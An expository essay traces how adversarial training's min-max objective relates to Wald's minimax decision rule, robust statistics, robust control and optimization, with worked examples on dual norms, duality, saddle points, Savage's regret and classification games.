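# Robust optimization and minimax decision theory before deep learning, and what adversarial training took from them

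## The worst-case training objective and the four older theories behind it

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that it still gives the right answer when somebody tampers slightly with its input. The learner searches for the most damaging small change to each input and then fits the model to the changed input, whereas ordinary training uses the data unchanged. Mathematically, this is a minimization problem with a maximization problem inside it, a form that statisticians, control engineers and operations researchers had studied for decades before deep learning.

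### From average loss to worst-case loss

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to a label, such as "pig". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on input $x$ when the right label is $y$. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make the classifier fail. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint to see.

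Ordinary training minimizes the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of input-label pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Nobody knows $D$ in full, so in practice the learner averages over a finite training set. The formula contains no adversary. According to the lecture notes, this makes adversarial examples unsurprising, since people optimize a model for average performance and then expect it to withstand deliberate attack.

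The worst-case training objective puts the adversary in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central object of their work:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation that the adversary adds to the input, and $S$ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. The adversary attacks the network by searching for the worst $\delta$ (the inner maximization), and the learner chooses $\theta$ to minimize the loss under that attack (the outer minimization). If the inner maximum is small enough at some input, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the classifier there, whatever method the attacker uses. Training against a list of known attacks does not guarantee this.

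The objective takes the maximum inside the average. The adversary picks a separate $\delta$ for every input, but the learner still averages over inputs, so a classifier that fails completely on one image in a thousand can score well.

Others had come close to this objective earlier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that adversarial training amounts to minimizing the worst-case error under an adversary's perturbation, and Mądry and colleagues credit two groups with versions of the min-max problem in 2015. Mądry and colleagues cover the older history in one sentence, writing that such formulations have "a long history in robust optimization, going back to Wald" and citing Abraham Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945 and a reprint of later work.

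That attribution is fair as to the form and loose as to the content. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, write Wald's criterion as

$$\inf_{\text{estimator}} \; \sup_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}\sim\mu}\left[\text{loss}\right]$$

where inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the limits that take their place when no choice attains them. Here the maximum stands outside the average, because what the statistician does not know is the distribution $\mu$ itself. Mądry and colleagues hold the distribution fixed and let the individual inputs move.

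### Four theories and their adversaries

Wald wanted to choose an estimator or a statistical test when the distribution of the data is unknown and a method that does well under one candidate distribution may do badly under another. In 1939, he proposed making the largest expected loss as small as possible. Owhadi and Scovel describe this as a game that the statistician plays against the Universe. They consider Wald's debt to John von Neumann's game theory evident because Wald cites him. According to a University of St Andrews biography, opinions differ on how much Wald relied on von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's 1939 paper drew almost no notice at first. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) loosened the theory's assumptions enough to cover most problems in the statistical literature, and a book of the same title followed in 1950.

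Peter Huber's robust statistics began in 1964 with a narrower concern, bad data points. The five readings 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean of 10, but if a recording error turns one of the 10s into 1000, the mean jumps to 208. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes Huber's contamination model, in which the data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. The adversary is whatever produces the contaminated data, such as a broken instrument or a careless clerk.

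Control engineers design a controller, such as an autopilot, from a mathematical model of the machine it will steer, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Robust control, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to George Zames in 1966, is the study of how to design controllers that perform acceptably despite that error. The adversary in this theory is the part of the machine that the model leaves out. A related subject, robust stability, is about whether the system stays stable at all when its parameters vary.

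Robust optimization grew out of planning problems, in which someone minimizes a cost subject to constraints whose coefficients are measured or guessed. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, stress that small errors in these coefficients may leave the computed answer far from optimal, badly in violation of its constraints, or both. In 1973 A. L. Soyster proposed requiring a plan to hold for every value of the data in a given set, with no probabilities attached, so the inexact data act as the adversary. Little work followed until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and Laurent El Ghaoui's group, took up the idea again with the help of fast new algorithms for convex problems.

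The four theories did not develop in a single line. Kuhn and colleagues write that the ideas of robust control developed independently of robust optimization, and they begin the history of robust optimization with Soyster, not Wald. Owhadi and Scovel, however, see Wald's influence in robust convex optimization and observe that Huber's problem fits easily into Wald's framework. The four theories certainly share a small body of mathematics.

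### Norms, and the adversary's best move against a linear model

Defining the set $S$ requires a way to measure the size of $\delta$. A norm, written $\lVert\delta\rVert$, assigns a length to a vector. For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$, the max norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest absolute value of any entry, 0.4. The Euclidean norm, or $\ell_2$ norm, is the ordinary length, 0.5, and the 1-norm, or $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. A norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all vectors whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$. For images the usual choice is the max-norm ball, which lets the attacker change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$.

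Now take a linear classifier, which computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ from a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. How large can that be? The answer defines the dual norm:

$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert u\rVert \le 1} w\cdot u, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$$

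Substituting $\delta = \varepsilon u$ into the first equation gives the second. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) works through this line by line for the max norm, whose dual is the 1-norm. In that case, the best perturbation moves each coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The dual of the 1-norm is the max norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

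Let $w = (3, -4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (0.6, 0.3)$. The score is $1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$, which means "yes". An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ wants to lower the score.

| Norm that limits the attacker | Shape of the ball in the plane | Most damaging $\delta$ | Drop in score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max norm | square | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Euclidean norm | disc | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 |
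| 1-norm | diamond | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The same budget flips the answer under the max norm but not under the other two norms, so a claim that a model is robust "at $\varepsilon = 0.1$" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the norm.

When an input has many dimensions, a perturbation that is small in the max norm can change a linear classifier's score substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 pixels, weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the shift is 0.7. They applied the exact worst-case perturbation to a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the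 error rate rose to 99%.

For this model the whole inner maximization disappears into a formula. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{z})$ at $z = -y(w\cdot x+b)$, the attacker can raise $z$ by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the learner minimizes the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\right)$$

(The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues also multiplies the norm by $y$, which gives it the wrong sign when $y = -1$.) In the small example, with $y = 1$, an attacker raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.74. The norm penalizes large weights. Statisticians usually add such a penalty to the training objective, but here it is inside the loss, so its effect fades on inputs that the model already classifies with a wide margin.

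### Convexity, duality and the order of play

A neural network allows no such formula, mainly because it lacks convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The function $t^2$ is convex. For example, the line between its points at $t=0$ and $t=2$ has height 2 at the midpoint, where the function equals 1. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down. Convexity matters because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong valley.

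Taking a worst case preserves convexity, since the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. If the loss is convex in $\theta$ for each fixed $\delta$, as it is for logistic regression, the outer minimization therefore remains convex. The inner maximization would be similarly well behaved if the loss were concave in $\delta$. The logistic loss is not, but it always increases with $z$, so the adversary only has to maximize a linear function. The loss of a deep network is in general neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in $\delta$.

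The order in which the two sides choose also matters. Suppose the learner has two models, A and B, the adversary two attacks, and the losses are these:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 |

If the learner must commit first, A risks a loss of 4 and B a loss of 3, so the learner takes B and loses 3. This is the min-max value. If the adversary commits first, the learner answers attack 1 with A (loss 1) and attack 2 with B (loss 2), so the adversary takes attack 2 and the loss is 2, the max-min value. Min-max is never below max-min, with or without convexity. Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, gives the short proof. For any model $w_0$ and any attack $z_0$,

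$$\min_w f(w, z_0) \;\le\; f(w_0, z_0) \;\le\; \max_z f(w_0, z)$$

Every number on the left is at most every number on the right, so the largest on the left is at most the smallest on the right. Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player has seen the other's choice.

When the two values are equal and both sides can attain them, the pair of choices is a saddle point, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Mądry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem", but for a deep network the term refers only to the min-max form, and a saddle point may not exist.

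Duality applies the same inequality to a single optimization problem with constraints. For example, the minimum of $t^2$ subject to $t \ge 1$ is 1. We can replace the constraint with a term added to the objective and minimize $t^2 + \lambda(1-t)$ over all $t$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is at least 0. The minimum lies at $t = \lambda/2$ and equals $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, which is 0.75 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1 for $\lambda = 2$. No multiplier gives more than 1. Weak duality is the general result that the minimum of the new problem never exceeds the minimum of the original. Strong duality means that the best multiplier makes the two equal. It holds for convex problems under mild conditions, for instance when some point strictly satisfies all the constraints, as $t=2$ does here.

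The adversary's problem is a maximization, so any feasible choice of dual variables gives an upper bound on the damage an allowed perturbation can do. Robust optimization uses this to turn a constraint that must hold for infinitely many data values into a finite one, called its "robust counterpart".

### Three questions for each theory

The theories differ in what they allow to vary. In Wald's theory it is the whole distribution, in Huber's a fraction of it, in control theory the behaviour of a component, in robust optimization the coefficients, and in adversarial training each input within $S$. The set of allowed variations is a modelling decision, and the guarantee holds only within it. Mądry and colleagues use the max-norm ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and say that fuller notions of similarity are needed. The lecture notes mention small rotations and shifts of an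 image, which such a ball does not capture.

A deployed network is fixed before the attacker chooses an attack, so the learner moves first and min-max is the right order. The planner in robust optimization also has to settle on a plan before the true data are known. A max-min value would be too optimistic for either of them.

The worst case can be hard to compute, which was an early problem for Wald's theory. His colleague Jacob Wolfowitz, whom Owhadi and Scovel quote, warned that satisfactory general methods for finding minimax solutions were not yet known. For a linear model, the worst case can be computed using the dual norm. For a neural network, the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three approaches: a local search, which finds some damaging perturbation and so bounds the worst case only from below; an exact combinatorial solution; and a convex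 relaxation, which bounds it from above. Only the exact solution and the relaxation can prove that an input is safe.

Mądry and colleagues criticize a result that shows how misleading a lower bound can be. In 2015, Uri Shaham and colleagues reported that a trained network kept 70% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.7 per pixel, but they had tested it only against a one-step attack. An attacker who can change every pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly for only one class.

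## Wald's minimax decision rule

Wald's theory concerns a person who has to act without knowing all the relevant facts. For example, an inspector tests 100 parts from a large delivery and has to estimate what share of the whole delivery is faulty.

### Losses, risk functions and priors

In Wald's setting, the unknown state of nature is the probability distribution $\mu$ that generates the data, and the statistician knows only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of candidates. A decision function $d$ assigns an action to every possible sample $X$. A loss function $L(\mu, a)$ measures the harm that action $a$ does when the state is $\mu$. Wald called it a weight function. He held that neither mathematics nor statistics can settle its shape (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). The loss is often an amount of money. Wald also considered the simplest case, in which a right decision has a loss of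 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.

The sample varies by chance, so the loss does too. Its average is the risk:

$$R(\mu, d) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[L(\mu, d(X))\right]$$

With losses of 0 and 1, the risk is the probability of a wrong decision. Wald later added the cost of gathering data to the risk. In early 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, had complained that statisticians' trials of naval shells went on long after a seasoned expert could have seen which method of firing was better. Wald devised a test that can stop after any observation, and in his full theory a decision function also specifies when to stop sampling.

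A decision function has one risk for each state, so comparing two decision functions means comparing two risk curves, which usually cross. One decision function dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A decision function is admissible if no other dominates it. Admissibility excludes very little. For example, *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) shows that, under squared error, an inspector can average the observed share with any fixed guess strictly between 0 and 1, giving the guess 80% of the weight, and the result is still admissible.

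Choosing among the admissible rules requires reducing each risk curve to one number. A Bayesian averages the risk over the states using a prior, which is a probability distribution $\pi$ on the states. The decision function with the lowest average risk is the Bayes solution for $\pi$. Wald's minimax solution is the decision function with the smallest maximum risk. A prior is least favourable if the lowest average risk under it is at least as high as under any other prior. In game theory terms, it is Nature's best mixed strategy.

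Wald did not think that a prior had to exist. According to Giocoli, he introduced priors in 1939 because they were useful for proving theorems, and he held that view through his 1950 book. In 1947, for example, he proved that under certain conditions, for any decision function there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state.

### Why a Bayes solution with constant risk is minimax

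Finding a minimax solution directly would mean computing the highest risk of every conceivable decision function. There is a shortcut. Suppose that $d_\pi$ is the Bayes solution for some prior $\pi$ and that its risk is the same number $c$ in every state. Then for any other decision function $d$,

$$\max_\mu R(\mu,d) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\pi}\left[R(\mu,d)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\pi}\left[R(\mu,d_\pi)\right] = c = \max_\mu R(\mu,d_\pi)$$

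The first inequality holds because a maximum is never below an average, and the second because $d_\pi$ has the lowest average risk under $\pi$. So no decision function has a maximum risk below $c$, and $d_\pi$ is minimax. The prior $\pi$ is also least favourable, because $d_\pi$ still has average risk $c$ under any other prior, so the best response to that prior has average risk $c$ or less.

Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, credit Wald with this method and call it completely satisfactory whenever the minimax estimate is the Bayes solution for some prior. This condition fails for the mean of a sample from a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$, which has constant risk $\sigma^2/n$ but is not the Bayes solution for any prior. Hoff proves that the sample mean is still minimax by using a sequence of increasingly wide priors whose Bayes risks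 increase towards $\sigma^2/n$.

### The inspector's estimate

Let $p$ be the true share of faulty parts and $X$ the number of faulty parts in a sample of $n$. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, has two parameters $a$ and $b$, and the Bayes solution is

$$d(X) = \frac{X+a}{n+a+b}$$

The inspector calculates as if $a$ faulty and $b$ sound parts had already turned up before the sample. The risk of this estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias:

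$$R(p,d) = \frac{np(1-p) + \left(a-(a+b)p\right)^2}{(n+a+b)^2}$$

With $a=b=\sqrt n/2$ the numerator becomes $np(1-p) + n(\tfrac12-p)^2 = n/4$, which does not depend on $p$. The estimate $(X+\sqrt n/2)/(n+\sqrt n)$ therefore has constant risk $1/\left(4(1+\sqrt n)^2\right)$. Since it is also a Bayes solution, it is minimax.

For $n=100$ the minimax estimate is $(X+5)/110$. Most people would use the observed share, $X/100$, whose risk is $p(1-p)/100$.

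| True share $p$ | Risk of $X/100$ | Risk of $(X+5)/110$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The observed share has a higher risk than the minimax estimate only when $p$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. At $p=0.5$, the minimax estimate lowers the risk by 17%, but at $p=0.01$ its risk is 21 times that of the observed share. An inspector who finds one faulty part in a sample of 100 would estimate the share at 6/110, or 5.5%, which is a very poor estimate for a factory that seldom ships more than a few per cent of bad parts.

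The trade-off looks even odder with more data. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) works out the example for a sample of 100,000. He attributes the example to Herman Rubin and cites *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) for its publication. At that sample size, the minimax estimate gains about 0.6% at $p=0.5$ and loses its advantage once $p$ is more than 0.04 away. Savage calculated that anyone who gives less than an 84% probability to $p$ lying between 0.4 and 0.6 will prefer the observed share.

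The result also depends on the loss function. If the loss is the squared error divided by $p(1-p)$, which gives errors more weight when $p$ is near 0 or 1, the observed share has constant risk $1/n$. Hoff points out that the observed share is then the minimax estimate.

### The case for the rule

Wald offered hardly any argument for minimax beyond calling it reasonable when a prior does not exist or is unknown. Savage gave a fuller defence but admitted that it was far from satisfactory.

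The defence of minimax assumes that the consequences of a decision can be placed on a numerical scale whose average is worth minimizing, and Bayesians agree. It also assumes, more contentiously, that the states have no probabilities. For someone who takes probability to mean long-run frequency, the faulty share of this particular delivery is a fixed number, so it has no probability distribution. If the inspector did have a trustworthy prior, the Bayes solution would be the obvious choice and this defence of minimax would not apply.

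Without a prior, the statistician can discard dominated decision functions but is left with far too many others. Choosing among them therefore depends on the last premise, that a ceiling on risk is especially valuable because it applies whatever the state turns out to be. Savage imagined an adviser who recommends a different act based on long experience or a broker's tip. The defender of minimax can answer that the most they can lose with their own act is a known, small amount, and that the adviser cannot guarantee the same for the alternative.

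This answer is persuasive only if the maximum loss is low. Savage thought it often would be, because an observation costs the same however much is at stake, so a cheap experiment can greatly reduce the possible loss on a large decision. When the maximum loss stays high, the answer gives little reason to prefer a bad guarantee to a slightly worse one.

### Nature's motives and the remote disaster

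The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that Nature is not an opponent. Sniedovich reproduces Arrow's example in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. One act yields 100 in one state and nothing in the other, while a second act yields 1 in both. Wald's rule chooses the second because its worst payoff is higher. Arrow thought it unreasonable to give up a chance of 100 for a sure 1 when nobody is trying to prevent the larger gain.

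Wald anticipated the accusation of paranoia. He wrote in 1950 that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but that it was perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature did. A better reply is that a bound on the loss holds whether or not anybody is hostile. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whom Sniedovich quotes, treat the malevolent opponent purely as a device for computing such bounds. This answers the accusation but not Arrow's example, because someone can know both guarantees and still prefer the act that might pay 100.

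A related objection is that a single unlikely state can determine the decision. In Sniedovich's example, a public authority chooses among five levels of protection against natural disasters. The table gives the total cost of each level, construction plus damage, in millions of dollars under five scenarios. The last column, calculated from the others, relates to regret.

| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest cost | Highest regret |
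| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The minimax choice is very high protection. It costs 1 million less than high protection in the fifth scenario and 6 million more in each of the others. Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra cost as an insurance premium. But people usually consider how likely a fire is before they insure against it, and the minimax rule doesn't take probabilities into account.

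### Regret

Savage's remedy was to judge each act by its regret, which is its cost minus the lowest cost of any available act in the same state. In the disaster example, the lowest costs in the successive scenarios are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, so very high protection has a regret of 12 in the first scenario. Minimizing the highest regret leads to low or medium protection instead.

Regret also fixes a serious flaw in how the original rule handles evidence. Savage described a person with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it costs 10 if it breaks and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. Following the test has an expected cost of $0.95\times1 + 0.05\times10 = 1.45$ if the ladder is defective. Only throwing the ladder away regardless of the test keeps the highest expected cost at 1, so minimax on costs rejects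 the ladder however many tests it passes. Regret instead measures cost relative to the best possible result in each state. Following the test then has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Throwing it away regardless has a regret of 2 if it is sound, so the person follows the test.

Savage thought the version based on losses rather than regret "utterly untenable" for statistics. Wald never adopted regret in print, but the two versions agree in the problems he regarded as typical, where some action always has zero loss. The inspector's problem is one of these, so switching to regret would not improve the estimate of 5.5%.

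The remedy also has a defect, which Herman Chernoff pointed out. Because regret depends on the best available act, adding an option that nobody will choose can change the choice among the rest. In the disaster example, removing very high protection makes low protection the choice, with a highest regret of 2 against 3 for medium. Restoring it and removing the no-protection option instead makes medium the choice by the same margin. The costs of low and medium protection are the same in both cases, and neither of the removed options would have been chosen.

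Savage conceded that this makes it absurd to say the rule selects the best act, and he defended it only as a rule of thumb. He thought the behaviour was less strange for a committee, since members who were about to agree on chicken may well compromise on duck when they learn that goose is available. Ranking acts by their worst possible outcome avoids the problem, because an act's worst outcome doesn't depend on which other acts are available. The two versions therefore have different flaws, and a user has to decide which matters more. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

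### Compromises and axioms

Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking acts by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes. In the disaster example, very high protection ranks first only if the worst outcome gets more than six-sevenths of the weight. This weight measures pessimism, and each user has to supply it. The average leaves out all outcomes between the two extremes.

Hodges and Lehmann suggested a more useful compromise in 1952. The statistician limits how far the highest risk may exceed the minimax value, then minimizes the average risk under a guessed prior among the decision functions within that limit. The limit holds even if the guess is badly wrong. Suppose the inspector tolerates an excess of 20% and guesses that all values of $p$ are equally likely. The Bayes solution is $(X+1)/102$. Its highest risk is 0.00240, 16% above the minimax value and so within the limit, and its average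 risk is 0.00163, 21% below that of the minimax estimate.

Another response is to ask what preferences would lead someone to choose the act with the best guarantee. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler answered this in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Most of their axioms are standard. The person can rank all acts consistently, small changes in probabilities do not cause jumps in the ranking, an act that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and the person is not indifferent to everything.

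Two further axioms distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure outcome never reverses their order. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third act. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two acts likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, a person may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. They may still prefer to let a fair coin pick the colour, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains.

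Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The person is an ordinary Bayesian if the set has a single member and follows Wald's rule if it contains every prior. The axioms do not determine the size of the set, so they support worst-case reasoning in general but not Wald's extreme version. If the authority in the disaster example is sure that the fifth scenario has a probability of at most 10%, the highest expected cost of high protection is 6.7 million, and very high protection, at 12 million, is no longer attractive.

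### Who moves first, and what a real opponent changes

In Wald's game against Nature the decision maker commits first, whereas in many games both sides choose at once. Sniedovich emphasizes that the solution therefore need not be an equilibrium. In the previous section's example, model A loses 1 to attack 1 and 4 to attack 2, while model B loses 3 and 2. The learner commits to B and loses 3 to attack 1. Switching to A would then reduce the loss to 1, but the learner has already committed. The guarantee of losing at most 3 holds without switching.

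Wald also allowed the decision maker to randomize. A learner who uses A a quarter of the time and B otherwise has an expected loss of 2.5 against either attack, provided the attacker knows the odds but not which model is in use. Randomizing makes the order of play irrelevant in finite games like this one. The inspector does not need to randomize, because the loss is a convex function of the estimate, and Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1950 that nonrandomized estimates are enough in that case.

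Someone who attacks a classifier does have a motive, so Arrow's objection no longer applies. The objection about remote states also loses most of its force, because a pattern of noise that a camera would rarely produce still matters if an attacker can produce it on demand. In the ladder example, if a saboteur supplies the ladder and will supply a defective one whenever that does more harm, following the test leads to an average loss of 1.45, and throwing the ladder away becomes the correct choice. These conclusions assume that the opponent's interests are directly opposed to the defender's and that the opponent can find the worst state.

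Assuming a hostile opponent does not determine which states belong in the set. Sniedovich argues that anyone who examines only a neighbourhood of some nominal value has to justify its centre, its size and the neglect of everything outside. A norm ball around a photograph is such a neighbourhood. Hoff shows how much the choice of set can matter. If the variance of a normal distribution is unknown and unbounded, every estimator of the mean has infinite maximum risk under squared error, so all of them are minimax and the rule cannot help choose between them. If the analyst assumes that the variance is at most $M$, the sample mean is minimax with a maximum risk of $M/n$, but a real attacker need not respect such a limit.

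In Wald's game, Nature picks a distribution before the sample is drawn, whereas the attacker in adversarial training sees each input before perturbing it. The training objective also averages over inputs, so it can rank models differently from a minimax rule. Suppose one network has a worst-case loss of 0.2 on each of 100 equally likely images, and another has a worst-case loss of 0 on 99 of them and 10 on the last. Adversarial training favours the second network because its average loss is 0.1 rather than 0.2, while a minimax rule over the images would favour the first because its largest loss is 0.2 rather than 10.

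## Saddle points and equilibria in classification games

In the example of models A and B, randomizing closes the gap between the min-max and max-min values. The learner's mixture limits the average loss to 2.5, and the adversary can guarantee the same 2.5 by tossing a coin to choose between the attacks. If a gap like this remains in classification, moving first puts the defender at a disadvantage, and a randomized defence may beat every fixed classifier.

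### The minimax theorems of von Neumann and Sion

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomizing always closes the gap in a finite zero-sum game, meaning one in which each player has finitely many options and one player's loss is the other's gain. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss when the learner uses model $i$ against attack $j$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose. Then

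$$\min_p \max_q \sum_{i,j} p_i L_{ij} q_j \;=\; \max_q \min_p \sum_{i,j} p_i L_{ij} q_j$$

and some pair $(p,q)$ attains both values, so the game has a saddle point. Duality gives a short proof. The learner minimizes a ceiling $v$ subject to $\sum_i p_i L_{ij} \le v$ for every attack $j$. The dual of this problem is the adversary's own problem, which is to maximize a floor $u$ subject to $\sum_j L_{ij} q_j \ge u$ for every model $i$. Everything here is linear, so strong duality holds and the best ceiling equals the best floor. Wald later extended the theorem to some infinite games for use in his own theory.

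Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem covers infinite sets of options more generally. The learner chooses $x$ from a set $X$ and the adversary chooses $y$ from a set $Y$. Both sets must be convex, and at least one must be compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded. The loss must be quasiconvex in $x$, meaning that for any level, the choices of $x$ with a loss at or below that level form a convex set. It must also be quasiconcave in $y$, meaning that the choices of $y$ with a loss at or above any level form a convex set. Finally, the loss must be lower semicontinuous in $x$ and upper semicontinuous in $y$, so at a limit point it may jump only downwards in $x$ and only upwards in $y$. Under these conditions, the min-max and max-min values are equal.

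Each of these games breaks one hypothesis, and a gap appears:

| What fails | Game | Min-max | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex sets | Models A and B, without randomizing | 3 | 2 |
| Quasiconcavity in $y$ | Loss $(x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Compactness | Loss $e^y/(e^x+e^y)$, with $x$ and $y$ any numbers from 0 up | 1 | 0 |
| Semicontinuity | Sion and Wolfe's game, with randomizing | 3/7 | 1/3 |

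In the third game, whoever names the much larger number wins, so the player who goes first loses. In the last game, which Sion and Philip Wolfe devised, the players pick numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The loss is −1 if $y < x < y+\tfrac12$, 0 if $x$ equals either end of that interval, and 1 otherwise.

Randomizing fixes the first two failures. It replaces each player's options with probability distributions over them, which form a convex set, and makes the expected loss linear in each distribution. In the second game, for instance, an adversary who tosses a coin to choose between $y=0$ and $y=1$ guarantees an average loss of at least 1/4. Randomizing does not fix the other two failures, so theorems about classifiers need assumptions about compactness and jumps even when both players may randomize.

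### Two small games

Suppose that an attacker has two perturbations of an image, and that each fools exactly one of two classifiers. The errors are:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the defender commits to one classifier, the attacker picks the perturbation that fools it, so the worst-case error is 1. If the defender instead uses classifier 1 with probability $p$, the perturbations succeed with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The larger of these is smallest at $p=1/2$, which cuts the worst-case error to 1/2. If the attacker also chooses between the two perturbations with equal probability, either classifier errs half the time, so these two random strategies form a saddle point.

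The coin toss helps only while its result stays hidden from the attacker. Even then, an attacker who can try three times, with a fresh toss each time, succeeds at least once with probability 7/8.

Other games have a saddle point without any randomness. Suppose half the inputs are "no" inputs at −1, half are "yes" inputs at +1, and the attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon = 1.5$. The classifier that answers "yes" above 0 has a worst-case error of 1, because the attacker can push every input past 0. A classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong on exactly the "no" inputs, whatever the attacker does, so its error is 1/2. The attacker can move all the inputs to 0, where the classes look identical and every classifier has an error of 1/2. This attack and the constant classifier form a saddle point, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

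The optimal classifier in this game is useless only because $\varepsilon$ is so large. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the obvious classifier makes no errors.

### From spam filters to arbitrary decision regions

Spammers learned to get past early filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game in which both sides have costs. A spammer disguises a message only if getting it through is worth more than the disguise costs. Such a game need not be zero-sum, so they looked for a Nash equilibrium, which extends the saddle point to non-zero-sum games.

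Dalvi and colleagues stated that an equilibrium always exists if changing one message into another either has a unit cost or is impossible for the spammer, and that finding it takes time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omitted the proof and did not specify whether the players may randomize. If randomizing is allowed, existence already follows from John Nash's theorem for finite games, and only the running time is new. The running time is of limited help, since just five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages and more than 4 billion classifiers. They left the general question open and computed only the spammer's lowest-cost disguise against an ordinary filter and the filter's best reply to it.

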